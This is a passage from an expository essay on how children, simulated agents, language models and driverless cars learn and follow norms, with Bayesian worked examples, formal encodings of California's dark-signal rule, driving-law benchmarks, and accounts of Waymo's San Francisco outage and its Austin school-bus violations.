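| Objects from the adult's bag | 1.56 | 1.13 | 0.38 |
| Rubbish from a trash bag | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.19 |

Most children did not object to most of the puppet's actions, perhaps partly out of shyness. But they protested about four times as often after seeing a stranger do something with rubbish deliberately as after seeing it done by accident, even though nothing suggested a rule. Schmidt and colleagues call this "promiscuous normativity".

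*Rethinking Norm Psychology* gives another explanation, in which a child can protest without any idea of a rule. Children may expect approval or a warm feeling when they see a familiar action, and dislike it when something else happens. By the age of three, some have learned that saying "No!" or "must" can make others change what they are doing. It also seems odd to credit children with grasping a norm when they have only seen one person do something once, with nobody showing approval.

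Familiarity alone can't explain these results, because the children who saw the accident also saw the object move in that way. It also doesn't easily explain why Max's announcement mattered, though the words "I'm gonna dax" could have made the children expect the game's movements, so that building surprised them. The article proposes testing this directly by making the puppet's right and wrong actions equally familiar.

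### Three drivers at an empty crossing

A machine that inferred a rule from every deliberate action would soon infer many rules that don't exist. Bayes' theorem can be used to calculate how much each observation should count as evidence.

Suppose a visitor from a country without stop signs watches drivers arrive at an empty crossing. If there is a rule that they must stop, each one stops with probability 0.9. If there isn't, a driver still stops occasionally, with probability 0.05, perhaps to check a map. The visitor starts with odds of 1 to 100 that the rule exists. Each stop multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.05, or 18, so if the drivers decide independently, three stops give

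(1/100) × 18³ ≈ 58 to 1

If a fourth driver doesn't stop, the visitor should multiply the odds by 0.1/0.95, or about 0.105, which cuts them to about 6 to 1. The visitor should now be about 86% sure of the rule, down from about 98%.

People's actions reveal a rule most clearly when they have no other reason to act that way, so this works so quickly only when the crossing is empty. When traffic is coming from the side, nearly everybody stops to avoid a collision, whatever the rule. If the two probabilities were 0.95 and 0.9, a stop would multiply the odds by only 1.06.

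The visitor's starting odds matter just as much. After a single stop, the odds in favour of a rule are still only 18 to 100. A child who corrects a puppet after seeing one action must either have started with a much higher expectation of a rule or be willing to protest on weak evidence. A high expectation may be reasonable for a three-year-old, since many of the odd things adults do follow a rule.

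The calculation also applies only if the visitor is already considering the right rule. "Stop at crossings", "stop at red octagons" and "stop at white lines" all predict the same behaviour at a crossing that has both an octagon and a line. Watching more stops there would not help the visitor choose between them, but watching a crossing with a line and no octagon would help.

### Sixty-eight candidate rules

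Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built simulated agents that make this kind of inference about many rules at once. The agents live on a grid and eat apples, which grow back more slowly if the river gets dirty. Each agent has its own territory and is a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian". The others can recognise its role from its appearance.

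Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan start with a Markov game, in which several agents act at each step and the next state of the world depends on the current state and all their actions. They add norms, which are rules that classify an agent's behaviour as compliant or not. A prohibition forbids an effect, such as stepping onto an apple in foreign territory. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, when more than 30% of the river is dirty, a cleaner must clean it within 20 steps.

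The researchers generated 68 candidate rules by combining such conditions. Some are sensible, but others are not, such as "if you're looking towards North, don't move at all". A learner initially gives each rule a 0.05 probability of being in force, so the expected number in force is about three or four.

To judge an action a in situation s, the learner asks how likely the action would be if a candidate rule ν were in force:

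P(a | s, ν) ∝ exp(Q^ν(s, a))

Here Q^ν(s, a) is the value of the action to an agent that plans ahead and accepts the rule, including a penalty of 1 for breaking a prohibition. Agents usually choose valuable actions but sometimes choose worse ones. In a simplified example, two actions would be equally attractive without the rule. If the rule forbids one of them, the probability of choosing the other rises from 0.50 to 0.73, so each compliant choice multiplies the odds in favour of the rule by 1.46. A learner would need to see 16 such choices in a row to raise its probability for the rule from 0.05 to 0.95, the level at which learners in the first experiment start to obey.

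With 68 rules there are 2⁶⁸, or about 3 × 10²⁰, possible sets of rules, far too many to compare. The learner therefore updates its belief in each rule separately. It also assumes that everyone else already knows the rules and that the same set of rules covers everyone, though a rule may be specific to a role. This is often false, but it saves the learner from working out what each of the others believes.

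In the first experiment, one learner watched three experienced agents follow five rules for 300 steps, and the researchers repeated this 13 times. By the end, the learner had found 83% of the rules on average, whereas earlier trial-and-error methods had needed millions of steps. But only 32% of the rules it inferred were real, which implies roughly four real rules and nine false ones.

Some of the false rules were about situations that never arose. For example, the learner inferred that nobody may move when more than 55% of the river is dirty, because the cleaners never let it get that dirty. It also inferred overlapping versions of the same rule, with thresholds of 30% and 40%, because it updated each one separately and could not discount one when the other already explained the behaviour.

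The learner also mostly missed a real rule, that farmers had to pay their cleaners in apples. To pay, farmers had to run after the cleaners, and they often failed. After 300 steps the learner gave this rule an average probability of only 0.4. It could not tell an agent that was trying to obey from one that had no such duty. Schmidt's three-year-olds could at least tell deliberate acts from accidental ones.

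### How a group comes to share its rules

In another experiment, three learners started with no rules in force and nobody to imitate, but each assumed that the group already shared some rules. Each repeatedly drew a set of rules at random, in proportion to how much it believed in them, and obeyed that set for 15 steps. The others took this behaviour as evidence of a shared rule, which made them more likely to obey it themselves. Eventually all three were nearly certain of the same rules, so their behaviour had made the initially false assumption true.

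The mechanism plausibly explains how expectations of the kind Lewis described could arise without an agreement, but it does little to favour useful rules. One rule, not to move while facing east, seems to have emerged in 6 of the 13 runs (the paper prints "0.46%", which must be a fraction). The agents disliked breaking any rule they believed in, so a pointless one could persist.

Rules can also die out. With six agents that aged and were replaced by novices, a prohibition on eating apples where few others grow survived even when a lifetime lasted only 50 steps, but obligations disappeared even when it lasted 600. Novices could learn a prohibition from everybody, while a young cleaner could learn the cleaner's duties only from the one other cleaner. The agents also redrew their rules every ten steps, so they often gave up on a duty halfway and left the novices with even less to observe.

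Groups of language models also form conventions. In Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli's *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), pairs of models played a game in which both gained if they chose the same name for something, and whole populations settled on one name. Lewis analysed this kind of coordination, but it differs from learning a convention that people already have. For example, driverless cars that agreed among themselves to keep left would still be dangerous in France, where people drive on the right.

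### When most people break the rule

Now suppose that there is a rule to stop at the visitor's crossing, but only one driver in five obeys it. Of ten drivers, two stop and eight don't. If the visitor still expects 90% of drivers to obey, these observations multiply the odds by

18² × 0.105⁸ ≈ 0.000005

and the visitor ends up with odds of about 20 million to 1 against a rule that exists. The more the visitor watches, the more certain the mistake becomes.

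Knowing the true rate of compliance would help only a little. Each stop would then multiply the odds by 0.2/0.05, or 4, and each failure to stop by 0.8/0.95, or about 0.84. The same ten drivers would raise the odds by a factor of about 4, bringing them to 1 to 25. It would take about 62 drivers to match the evidence from the first three stops in the earlier example. In practice the visitor wouldn't know the rate, and would find it hard to tell whether a few drivers were obeying a widely ignored rule or just being cautious where there was no rule.

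A learner that watches traffic faces this problem wherever many drivers break a rule, such as the rule against passing a stopped school bus, which some human drivers broke in Austin, Texas. These violations don't weaken the rule, but a learner that judged it by counting passing cars would infer that they do.

Other people's reactions are often better evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that somebody sounds a horn at a driver who fails to stop with probability 0.3 if the rule exists and 0.01 if it doesn't. A horn then multiplies the odds by 30, and silence by only about 0.71. If two of the eight offenders get a horn, the reactions multiply the odds by

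30² × 0.71⁶ ≈ 112

Together with the factor of 4 from the drivers' own behaviour, the evidence from protest raises the visitor's odds in favour of the rule from 1:100 to between 4:1 and 5:1. Protest is informative here because each violation gives people an occasion to show what they expect, and violations are frequent.

Even infants seem to connect conformity with approval. In *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms*, Köster and Hepach (2024) measured the pupils of 11-month-olds, because pupils widen with surprise. The infants were surprised when a group shunned someone who behaved like the others, or welcomed someone who behaved differently.

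But children don't always give reactions priority. *Groups' Actions Trump Injunctive Reaction in an Incidental Observation by Young Children* reports that what a group did influenced children more than the reaction to it. Copying the group is sensible where most people keep the rules. Similarly, Schroeder, Darling and Blake (2025), in *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms*, find that children quickly learn how generous people are in a new place and adjust their own behaviour to match.

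Protest can mislead too. An impatient driver may honk at somebody who did stop, and a machine that took the horn as evidence of a violation would learn the opposite of the rule. A violation may also draw no protest because nobody dares to complain.

The agents in Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's experiments had a built-in motive to comply and never punished each other. The researchers point out that designers can often give machines the same motive. They add that punishment both provides evidence that a rule exists and motivates obedience; a machine already motivated to comply needs only the evidence.

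### Arrows that have to stay warm

Some rules are useful mainly because they let people see whether their group enforces its rules. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2019) introduces this idea with the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part over a grill, and keep the arrows warm. On nine foraging trips, the men carried 402 arrows but used nine of them, because they shot most of their game with a shotgun.

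A machine that watched them to learn how to make arrows might skip the warming and the dark feathers, which don't seem to help an arrow fly. That would probably be a mistake, because when one man makes very long arrows with bright feathers, the others mock him and regard his arrows as a sign that he is losing his "Awá-ness".

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a rule silly if following it brings no direct material benefit to anyone else, and important if it does. They stress that silly rules aren't silly to the people who follow them. By this definition, stopping at an empty crossing is silly on that occasion, though the rule is important in general.

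In their model, the members of a group meet in random pairs. In each meeting, one member is the potential victim of a violation and the other is a bystander. An outsider obeys the rule if the bystander is the kind of person who punishes violations, and breaks it otherwise. With an important rule, the victim gains 1 if the outsider obeys and loses 1 if not. With a silly rule, the victim gains and loses nothing. If a proportion θ of the group are punishers, an important meeting is worth on average

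θ − (1 − θ) = 2θ − 1

before costs, so staying in the group is worthwhile only if more than half of its members are punishers. Nobody knows θ. Members estimate it from the meetings they have had, and leave if their prospects look too poor. Punishers also pay a small cost in every meeting to signal that they will punish.

The researchers add silly meetings to the important ones instead of replacing them. If 90% of the rules are silly, a member has nine harmless meetings for each important one, and learns as much about θ from a harmless meeting as from an important one.

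Such information does little to help a group that is already confident. When members started with beliefs equivalent to having seen 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers, silly rules were a burden with no benefit, and groups with many of them shrank and collapsed more often.

The researchers then shook the members' confidence by reducing those numbers to 1.2 and 0.8. The estimate of θ was still 0.6, but a single meeting with a non-punisher would now lower it to

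1.2 / (1.2 + 0.8 + 1) = 0.4

and make the group look like a bad bargain. With the old beliefs, the estimate would have fallen only to about 0.59. If signalling was cheap enough, around 75% of the groups in which 90% of the rules were silly survived for 250 time steps, while groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members. When the true proportion of punishers fell to 40%, the groups with many silly rules broke up faster, which was the right response, since membership no longer paid.

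The model depends heavily on the assumption that the same people enforce both kinds of rule, so somebody who punishes a breach of the dress code also punishes theft. In a neighbourhood where people complain about untrimmed hedges but never about speeding, a newcomer would learn nothing about speeding from the complaints about hedges, or would draw the wrong conclusion.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask what happens if many artificial agents, such as self-driving cars, join a group and ignore its silly rules. If the assumption roughly holds, people would then have fewer chances to see whether others still enforce the rules, but the researchers leave the question open. They say more firmly that a machine should be able to tell the two kinds of rule apart, because silly rules can vary from place to place for no reason and a machine that can't keep every rule should give up the silly ones first.

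### Poisonous berries

A silly rule can also give a group practice in enforcement. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) describes simulated agents that learn by trial and error from the pixels they see. The agents collect berries of 24 colours, each worth 4 points. One colour is poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent collects it, every further berry is worth 1 point instead of 4. The delay makes it hard for the agent to learn which berry caused the loss.

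In some groups, eating the poisonous berry is taboo, and an agent that does so changes colour in the eyes of the others. Any agent can fire a "punishing beam", which costs it 20 points and its target 35. If the target has broken a taboo, the agent that fired also receives 35 points, for a net gain of 15. Let q be the probability that the target has broken a taboo. Firing then pays if

15q > 20(1 − q), which is the same as q > 0.57

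so agents have to learn to recognise offenders fairly reliably before punishment becomes worthwhile.

The taboo helped because an agent could learn to avoid the poison from the immediate punishment instead of the delayed harm. When a second taboo was added, on a harmless berry, agents learned to punish and comply faster and more stably, and they did better in the middle stages of learning. A likely reason is that the second taboo creates more offenders, and punishing takes the same skill for both taboos. An agent that ate berries of all colours equally would break a taboo with 1 berry in 12 instead of 1 in 24.

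However, the game marks offenders by changing their colour, so these agents don't infer what the rules are. In real life, a newcomer who sees somebody punished has no such marker and has to work out what the punishment was for.

### Learning from what people say

Asking about a rule is often easier than watching others obey it. Olson and Forbus wrote a program that learns norms from sentences, and they had to decide what it should conclude when people disagree. In their example, a bus driver says that you may eat on the bus, two friends say that you should not, a stranger says that you should, and a sign permits it. The program counts two statements for "optional" (the driver and the sign), two for "impermissible" (the friends) and one for "obligatory" (the stranger).

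It gives each statement a weight of 0.9 and leaves 0.1 undecided. To combine them it uses Dempster's rule, which multiplies the weights, discards combinations that contradict each other, and rescales the rest to add up to one. If k of the five statements support a status, its weight before rescaling is

(1 − 0.1^k) × 0.1^(5−k)

This gives 0.00099 each for "optional" and "impermissible", 0.00009 for "obligatory", and 0.00001 undecided. After rescaling, the first two have about 0.48 each, "obligatory" has 0.04, and 0.005 remains undecided.

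The even split is reasonable, but the undecided share is too small. The rule discarded 99.8% of the total weight as contradictory, and a person who heard five such conflicting statements would probably feel less sure than before. The program also gives the stranger's statements as much weight as the driver's, though the driver is more likely to know. Olson and Forbus record the source of every statement, so a later version could weight sources differently.

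In a test, the program recognised all 100 sentences that taught norms and wrongly extracted a norm from four of the 135 that did not. It then correctly answered all 94 questions about what it had learned. The sentences were short and simple, and the test measured whether the program had understood its teachers without checking whether they were right.

Wording also influences children. Li, Britvan and Tomasello (2021), in *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences*, asked 104 children aged about three and a half to choose items for a tea party. They gave up their own choice more often for an alternative presented as the norm than for one presented as a personal preference, even when the speaker was another child.

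What people say also changes as they pass it on. In *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, the first participants learned only that an action was inadvisable, such as eating poisonous berries. They taught others, who then taught others. The teachers increasingly left out the reason and gave only the order, such as "Don't eat the purple berries!", which learners tended to take as a sign that the action was forbidden. By the fourth generation, participants believed that the action was impermissible and that offenders should expect punishment. A model trained on such orders can learn the prohibition without learning about the poison, and nothing it learned would then exempt a harmless purple berry.

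Text can also preserve rules that people have abandoned. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* discusses a proposal to teach machines norms from children's stories, and warns that stories from even ten years ago may reflect ideas about parenting that are now out of fashion. A robot that learned from them could perpetuate those norms. A robot that watched people would detect the change sooner, as long as it could tell a rule that has lapsed from one that people are merely breaking.

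## Dark traffic lights and conventions written as rules

Engineers can program a rule into a machine so that it doesn't have to infer the rule from behaviour. Waymo had done this for junctions where the traffic lights have failed, but many of its driverless taxis still got stuck when a power cut turned off lights across San Francisco on Saturday 20 December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that the outage affected 130,000 customers at one point and that videos showed Waymo cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Fortune (2025) reported that Waymo suspended its service and resumed it on Sunday evening.

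Section 21800 of California's Vehicle Code, which the American Public Works Association reproduces online, requires drivers who approach a junction with inoperative signals to stop, and allows them to proceed with caution when it is safe. The California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook* gives learners a simpler version, which is to stop as if there were stop signs in all directions.

### Why the cars waited

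Waymo designed its cars to handle dark signals as four-way stops, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that Saturday, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But a car sometimes sends a request to remote staff to confirm its choice first. Staff can advise on the safest action but don't take control of the car, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains. During the outage, so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion.

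This can happen suddenly. Suppose ten people answer requests and each answer takes 30 seconds, so together they can handle 20 a minute. If 15 requests arrive each minute, most cars get a quick answer. If 30 arrive, the queue grows by ten every minute, so after 20 minutes 200 cars are waiting and the last of them will wait another ten minutes. This is consistent with Waymo's statement that its procedure had worked in smaller outages.

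Waymo's account gives no figures for the requests or the waiting times, and a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society argued that the company should be much more forthcoming. Pedestrians may have been a second cause. The Drive quotes a passenger who gave up and walked, and who thought the many people crossing the street had confused the car. A car that is allowed to go only when it is safe can wait a long time if pedestrians keep coming.

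Stopping when unsure is the usual policy for driverless cars, according to a second Fortune (2025) article. This is sensible for a single car, but many cars stopping at the same junctions can block everyone else, including ambulances.

Waymo's main remedy was a software update for the whole fleet that gives the cars information about regional outages, so that they can cross more decisively. It also began to revise its confirmation procedure and its emergency plans. The company doesn't explain how the cars use the information, but Bayes' theorem shows why it should help. Suppose one signal in 1,000 is dead on an ordinary day. A dead signal looks unlit to the car 95% of the time, and a working one does so 1% of the time, perhaps because of glare. The probability that an unlit-looking signal is really dead is then

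0.001 × 0.95 / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.09

and asking a human seems reasonable. In a district where half the signals have lost power, the same picture gives a probability of about 0.99.

### Seeing that a light is off

A classifier whose only labels are red, yellow and green has no correct label for an unlit traffic light. Engineers can add a "dark" label, but at night, if the street lamps are out too, the camera may not pick up the traffic light at all. A map of traffic light locations would help, as it does when a hedge hides a stop sign.

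An unlit traffic light doesn't always oblige drivers to stop. The signals that meter traffic on motorway ramps are often off outside rush hour, and some pedestrian beacons stay dark until somebody presses the button. Drivers may pass both without stopping while they are unlit. A flashing red light is also dark between flashes, so it can look the same as a dead one in a single photograph. In Grice's terms, an unlit lamp may be a natural sign that the power has failed, but the duty to stop comes from the law.

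### Writing the rule in symbols

A program needs this law in a form it can calculate with. The first part is a counts-as rule, the kind that Searle's formula describes. For a junction j,

dark(j) ⇒_C allway(j)

The left side means that the signal at j is unlit, and the right side means that j has the status of an all-way stop. The double arrow means "counts as", and the subscript C limits the rule to a context, here junctions where the signals normally run all day. An unlit ramp meter would satisfy the left side, but it is outside this context, so the rule would not apply.

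An all-way stop creates duties, for which logicians use the operators of deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. O φ means that φ is obligatory and P φ that it is permitted. Each can be defined through the other:

P φ = ¬O ¬φ

An action φ is forbidden if there is an obligation not to do it, written O ¬φ, and permitted if there is no such obligation. An obligation to do φ, written O φ, does not imply that φ happens. Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2018), in *Norms, Institutions, and Robots*, give this as the reason deontic logic became the dominant tool for modelling norms, since other methods could not describe behaviour that is illegal but still possible.

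Temporal logic adds the order of events. The duty to stop before crossing can be written as

G((a ∧ d) → (¬e W s))

The letters stand for facts that are true or false at each moment:

- a: the car has just come within 30 metres of the junction.
- d: the signal is dark.
- e: the car is in the junction.
- s: the car is standing at the stop line.

G means "at every moment", ∧ means "and", → means "if … then", ¬ means "not", and W means "until, if that ever happens". The formula means that at every moment, if the car has just come within 30 metres and the signal is dark, then the car is not in the junction until it has stood at the line. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff wrote rules for junctions in temporal logic in 2022.

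Small choices in such a formula change what the car must do. If a were true during the whole approach, the car would have to stop again as soon as it pulled away from the line. Because a is true only at 30 metres, the formula does not require the car to stop if the light fails when the car is 20 metres away.

A car that stops at the line and stays there for an hour also satisfies the formula. The permission to proceed doesn't change this, because a permission can't be broken by not using it. To rule out endless waiting, an engineer has to add a second requirement, such as

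G((s ∧ f) → ◇≤10 e)

where f means that the way is free and ◇≤10 means "at some moment in the next ten seconds". The Vehicle Code sets no such limit here, so somebody has to choose the ten.

### Who goes first

The stop is the easy part of the dark-light rule. For cars x and y at a dark junction, the rest can be written as a list of rules with an order of precedence:

1. If j is an all-way stop, x must stop: O stop(x).
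2. If x has stopped and it is safe, x may go: P enter(x).
3. If x and y enter from different roads at the same time and y is on x's right, x must yield: O yield(x, y).
4. If they enter at the same time, x's road ends at the junction and y's continues, x must yield: O yield(x, y).
5. If an officer is directing traffic, x must do what the officer signals.

Rule 5 overrides all the others, and rule 4 overrides rule 3. The second priority is necessary at a T-junction. Suppose car A is on the through road, and car B arrives from A's right on the road that ends. Rule 3 requires A to yield to B, but rule 4 requires B to yield to A, so without an order of precedence neither car may go. The statute avoids this by making the ending road an exception to the rule about yielding to cars from the right.

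The section also lists exceptions. One, also in Humboldt County's copy of the code, covers two vehicles approaching from opposite directions when one is turning left. Another covers any junction "controlled by an official traffic control signal". A programmer who took this to mean any junction with a signal installed would cancel the dark-light rule everywhere, since a dark junction has a signal too. Human readers understand that a signal without power isn't controlling anything, but a program needs a definition of "controlled" that excludes unpowered signals.

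The statute also has a gap, because it mentions only two vehicles. If four cars arrive at the same time from four directions, each has another car on its right. Rule 3 then requires every car to yield to the next, and nobody can go. People usually solve this with a wave or by somebody edging forward.

### Institutions for robots

The formulas so far mention junctions and cars directly. Tomic and colleagues separate the abstract rules from the physical things, so that the same rules can serve in different places. They call a set of rules an institution and define it as

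I = ⟨Arts, Roles, Acts, Norms⟩

In football, the artifacts (Arts) include the ball and the goals, the roles include goalkeeper and referee, and the acts include attacking and defending. A norm combines these, as in must((goalkeeper, defend, ownGoal)). Other norms specify where an act has to happen, or which of two acts comes first.

A second structure, the domain, lists the actual agents and objects, what each agent can do, and how the situation can change. A grounding connects the two structures through a collection of counts-as rules, for which the researchers cite Searle's formula. For example, when children play football in a meadow, two trees may count as goal posts and Tom as the goalkeeper. The researchers call a grounding admissible if every role has the right number of players and the players can physically do what the norms oblige them to do.

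The meaning of a norm is a set of trajectories, which are records of how everything changes over time. In one example, a robot gives a woman called Sally cash, and she gives it either a battery or cash in return. Only the exchange of cash for a battery is a trade, because in this grounding only the battery counts as goods.

Tomic and colleagues also used their system to run a chasing game between two robots. They could replace one robot with a child by changing a single part of the grounding. The software could handle a power cut in a similar way, by no longer treating the junction as signal-controlled and grounding the norms of an all-way stop in the same road and cars.

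Depending on what the robot already knows, the scheme leads to different problems:

| Problem | Known | To be found |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Institution, grounding and behaviour | Whether the behaviour keeps the norms |
| Planning | Institution and grounding | Behaviour that keeps the norms |
| Recognition | Institution and behaviour | Who and what has which role |
| Relational learning | Institution, grounding and behaviour | What the norms require in practice |
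| Institution learning | Behaviour | The institution and its grounding |

The paper works out verification in detail and gives an example of planning, but it leaves the learning problems open. These problems are hard because the same behaviour can fit several institutions. For example, two people with a ball might be playing football, basketball or tennis.

The scheme has operators for "must" and "must not" but none for permission, so it can't directly express that a driver may go. It also handles only one institution at a time. Children who play football at school, for example, have to follow both the rules of football and the school's rules, and the researchers leave such combinations for later work.

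### How well models know traffic law

Language models have been trained on many driving handbooks, so engineers might not have to write all these rules by hand. In *Passing the Driving Knowledge Test*, Wei, Liu and Ohn-Bar (2025) built a test, DriveQA, from the handbooks of all 50 US states and Washington, DC. It has about 26,000 multiple-choice questions in text and 448,000 with pictures.

GPT-4o, a model from 2024, answered 91.96% of the text questions correctly, and 97.27% of those on right of way and lane choice, when it could reason step by step and look up handbook passages. It identified about 94% of the signs in pictures, but scored only 50% to 60% on picture questions about right of way at junctions, depending on the type of junction and the camera angle. The text and picture questions differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the model could state the rule much better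 than it could work out from a picture which car the rule favoured.

GPT-4o's score of 91.96% may be inflated, because it also wrote the text questions, which people then checked. On a harder set of text questions, its score fell to 78.91%.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DriveCombo*, tested how well 14 models handle several rules at once. The questions use simulated scenes and rules from five countries, and have five levels of difficulty. The table shows the percentage accuracy of GPT-5 pro, the best of the models. Guessing would give 25%.

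| Level | With pictures | With a text description instead |
|---|---|---|
| 1. One rule | 86.91 | 89.23 |
| 2. Several static rules, such as signs | 83.66 | 86.96 |
| 3. Several rules about other road users | 72.06 | 77.53 |
| 4. Both kinds together | 69.82 | 75.78 |
| 5. Rules in conflict | 44.19 | 47.42 |

At level 5, one rule obliges the driver to do something that another forbids, such as changing lanes (O φ and O ¬φ), and the driver has to know which rule takes precedence. Replacing the pictures with text raised the models' scores by only about three points, so misreading the pictures can't explain most of the errors. Thirty human drivers scored over 98% on a sample of questions from each level.

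The right answers at level 5 depend on principles of priority, for which the paper cites two Chinese laws, although the rules come from five countries. Some answers marked wrong might therefore be defensible in other countries. This probably doesn't explain the 25-point drop from level 4. The models are no longer the newest, so current ones may do better.

### Looking up the local rule

A car that crosses a border could look up the rules instead of relying on what its model learned in training. Usually, software divides a handbook into passages and converts each into a list of numbers. It does the same with a description of the scene, finds the passages whose numbers are most similar to the description's, and gives those passages to the model with the question.

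Adding look-up to step-by-step reasoning has brought modest gains. It raised the average scores of five small models by 4 to 15 points in DriveQA, and those of another five by only about 3 to 5 points in DriveCombo. One reason is that a similar passage may not be the one that applies. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* makes this criticism of language models that search the law without first analysing the scene.

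*Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a method that connects Chinese traffic law to structured descriptions of scenes. On 5,897 scenes, it improved the matching of laws to scenes by 29.1%, and the accuracy of the resulting duties and prohibitions by 36.9% and 38.2%. These figures are improvements, so they don't show how often the method is right. The researchers also built an onboard monitor that checks in real time whether a vehicle is obeying the law.

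A dark traffic light would be difficult for any such search, because if the description of the scene doesn't mention that the light is off, nothing prompts the software to look for the rule.

### From knowing the rule to driving by it

In *TrafficSignBench*, Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues (2026) tested driving rather than answers to questions. They programmed the rules for 34 Russian road signs into a simulator and built 5,800 test scenes on real street layouts. In many scenes, the shortest route is forbidden. A planner, the software that chooses the car's path and speed, passes if it obeys the sign and reaches its destination.

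Eight standard planners passed in only 2.9% to 9.0% of cases, but they had no explicit access to the rules. When the researchers added written rules from outside, for example by making the car brake hard before a stop line, one planner, CaRL, went from 2.9% to 80.0% without any change to its neural network. This method had an advantage, however, because it was given the rule that each scene tested.

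The researchers then used successful drives by such rule-following planners to train another planner, PlanT-2, which also received the signs as data. Its score rose from 5.9% to 72.3%. When they hid the identity of the signs in a sample of scenes, the score dropped from 72.8% to 15.4%, so the planner had learned to use them.

The trained planner broke the sign's rule in only 3.4% of all test drives. In another 24.7% it obeyed the sign but didn't arrive, because it crashed, left the road or got stuck. A test of compliance alone would have counted those drives as successes, just as a car that never leaves the line satisfies the formula for the dark light.

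The simulator gives planners the signs as data, so the test doesn't cover detecting them. It also omits signs that apply only at certain times or to certain vehicles, and rules that don't depend on a sign. Each scene mainly tests one rule.

### What a list of rules leaves out

The best argument for written rules is that people can check them before a car drives. Anyone who reads rules 3 and 4 together can find the deadlock at the T-junction, and a programmer can fix it with one line. In a network trained on recorded driving, the same fault might appear only when two cars meet at such a junction. Written rules are also easier to change when the law changes. Engineers can combine the two approaches, as in the training of PlanT-2, where written rules produced the examples from which the network learned.

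Sileno (2024), in *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!*, gives the main objection. A program can draw valid conclusions from its rules, but nobody can be certain that the rules capture the law or include every relevant fact. Legislators use words such as "reasonable" partly because they can't foresee every case. The dark-light rule uses "safe" and "with caution" in the same way, and even "inoperative" is unclear if one lamp out of three still works.

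Programmers often deal with unknown exceptions by adding a condition to the rule:

dark(j) ∧ not exception(j) → allway(j)

The program then needs a default for cases where it can't determine whether there is an exception. Assuming there is none means the car will sometimes cross when it shouldn't, while requiring proof means it will often stand still. Waymo's confirmation requests were a compromise in which a human settled the doubtful cases.

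As Sileno acknowledges, his objection also applies to learned systems. Training data can be unrepresentative or out of date, and an exception that nobody wrote down may also be missing from the recordings. Incompleteness is therefore a weak reason to prefer learning to written rules, but a better reason to let people correct either kind of system. Sileno wants designers to include ways to appeal against and overrule automatic decisions.

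The outage showed that that remedy works only if enough people are available to overrule the machines. Engineers also have to write a rule for what the car does when nobody answers. The car might cross slowly after 20 seconds if the way is clear, and otherwise pull over where it blocks no one.

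## School buses in Austin

Waymo's cars stood still during the San Francisco power failure partly because too few people were free to respond to their requests for help. Three weeks later, on 12 January 2026, a waiting Waymo car in Austin, Texas, did get a response and then drove past a school bus that was picking up children. Waymo's cars had been passing stopped school buses in Austin and Atlanta since 2025, and the company had filed a recall over the problem a month before this incident.

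An American school bus carries its own traffic signs. When children get on or off, the driver switches on flashing red lights and swings out a stop arm, a small red octagon on the left side of the bus. Many buses also have a crossing control arm, a bar at the front that keeps children from walking where the driver can't see them. All 50 states require other drivers to stop, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).

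The stop sign on a school bus looks like the one on a post, but instead of stopping, giving way and driving on, a driver must stay stopped until the bus's lights go off and the arm folds back. On an undivided road, this also applies to oncoming drivers. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs transport for the Austin school district, says in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that Waymo's cars treated the bus like a stop sign, and that some didn't stop at all.

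### From Atlanta to a recall

Atlanta's public schools reported six cases between May and 11 November 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). A local television station broadcast video of one in September. On 17 October, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation because of media coverage.

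NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta on 22 September in which a driverless car came out of a side street to the right of a stopped bus. The car stopped at first, then steered around the front of the bus, past the crossing control arm and close to children getting off. It then turned left and drove along the whole left side of the bus, past the stop arm.

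Austin has much better records than Atlanta because all 519 of its school buses have had cameras since 2024. The camera company's staff filter the recordings, the district's police decide whether there was a violation, and the vehicle's owner gets a citation by post (FOX 7 Austin, *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*). By 20 November, the district had counted 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year. In one, a car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the bus was still in the road (NPR, *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*, 2025).

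Waymo told the district on 5 November that it had updated the software. The district replied on 20 November that five violations had happened since then, and demanded that Waymo stop operating during school bus hours. Waymo installed the update gradually and didn't finish until 17 November, so some of the cars may still have had the old version. This makes the five violations weaker evidence against the update.

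Four days after the district's letter, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had paused, whether it had a fix and whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's safety board decided on a recall on 2 December, and the company filed it on 10 December. It covered 3,067 vehicles.

A software recall is a formal notice of a safety defect that the company remedies with an update. Waymo owned every affected car and had finished updating them more than three weeks earlier, so the notice didn't change how the cars drove. Many accounts nevertheless describe the November update and the December recall as two separate attempts to fix the problem.

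### Yielding to a bus by driving past it

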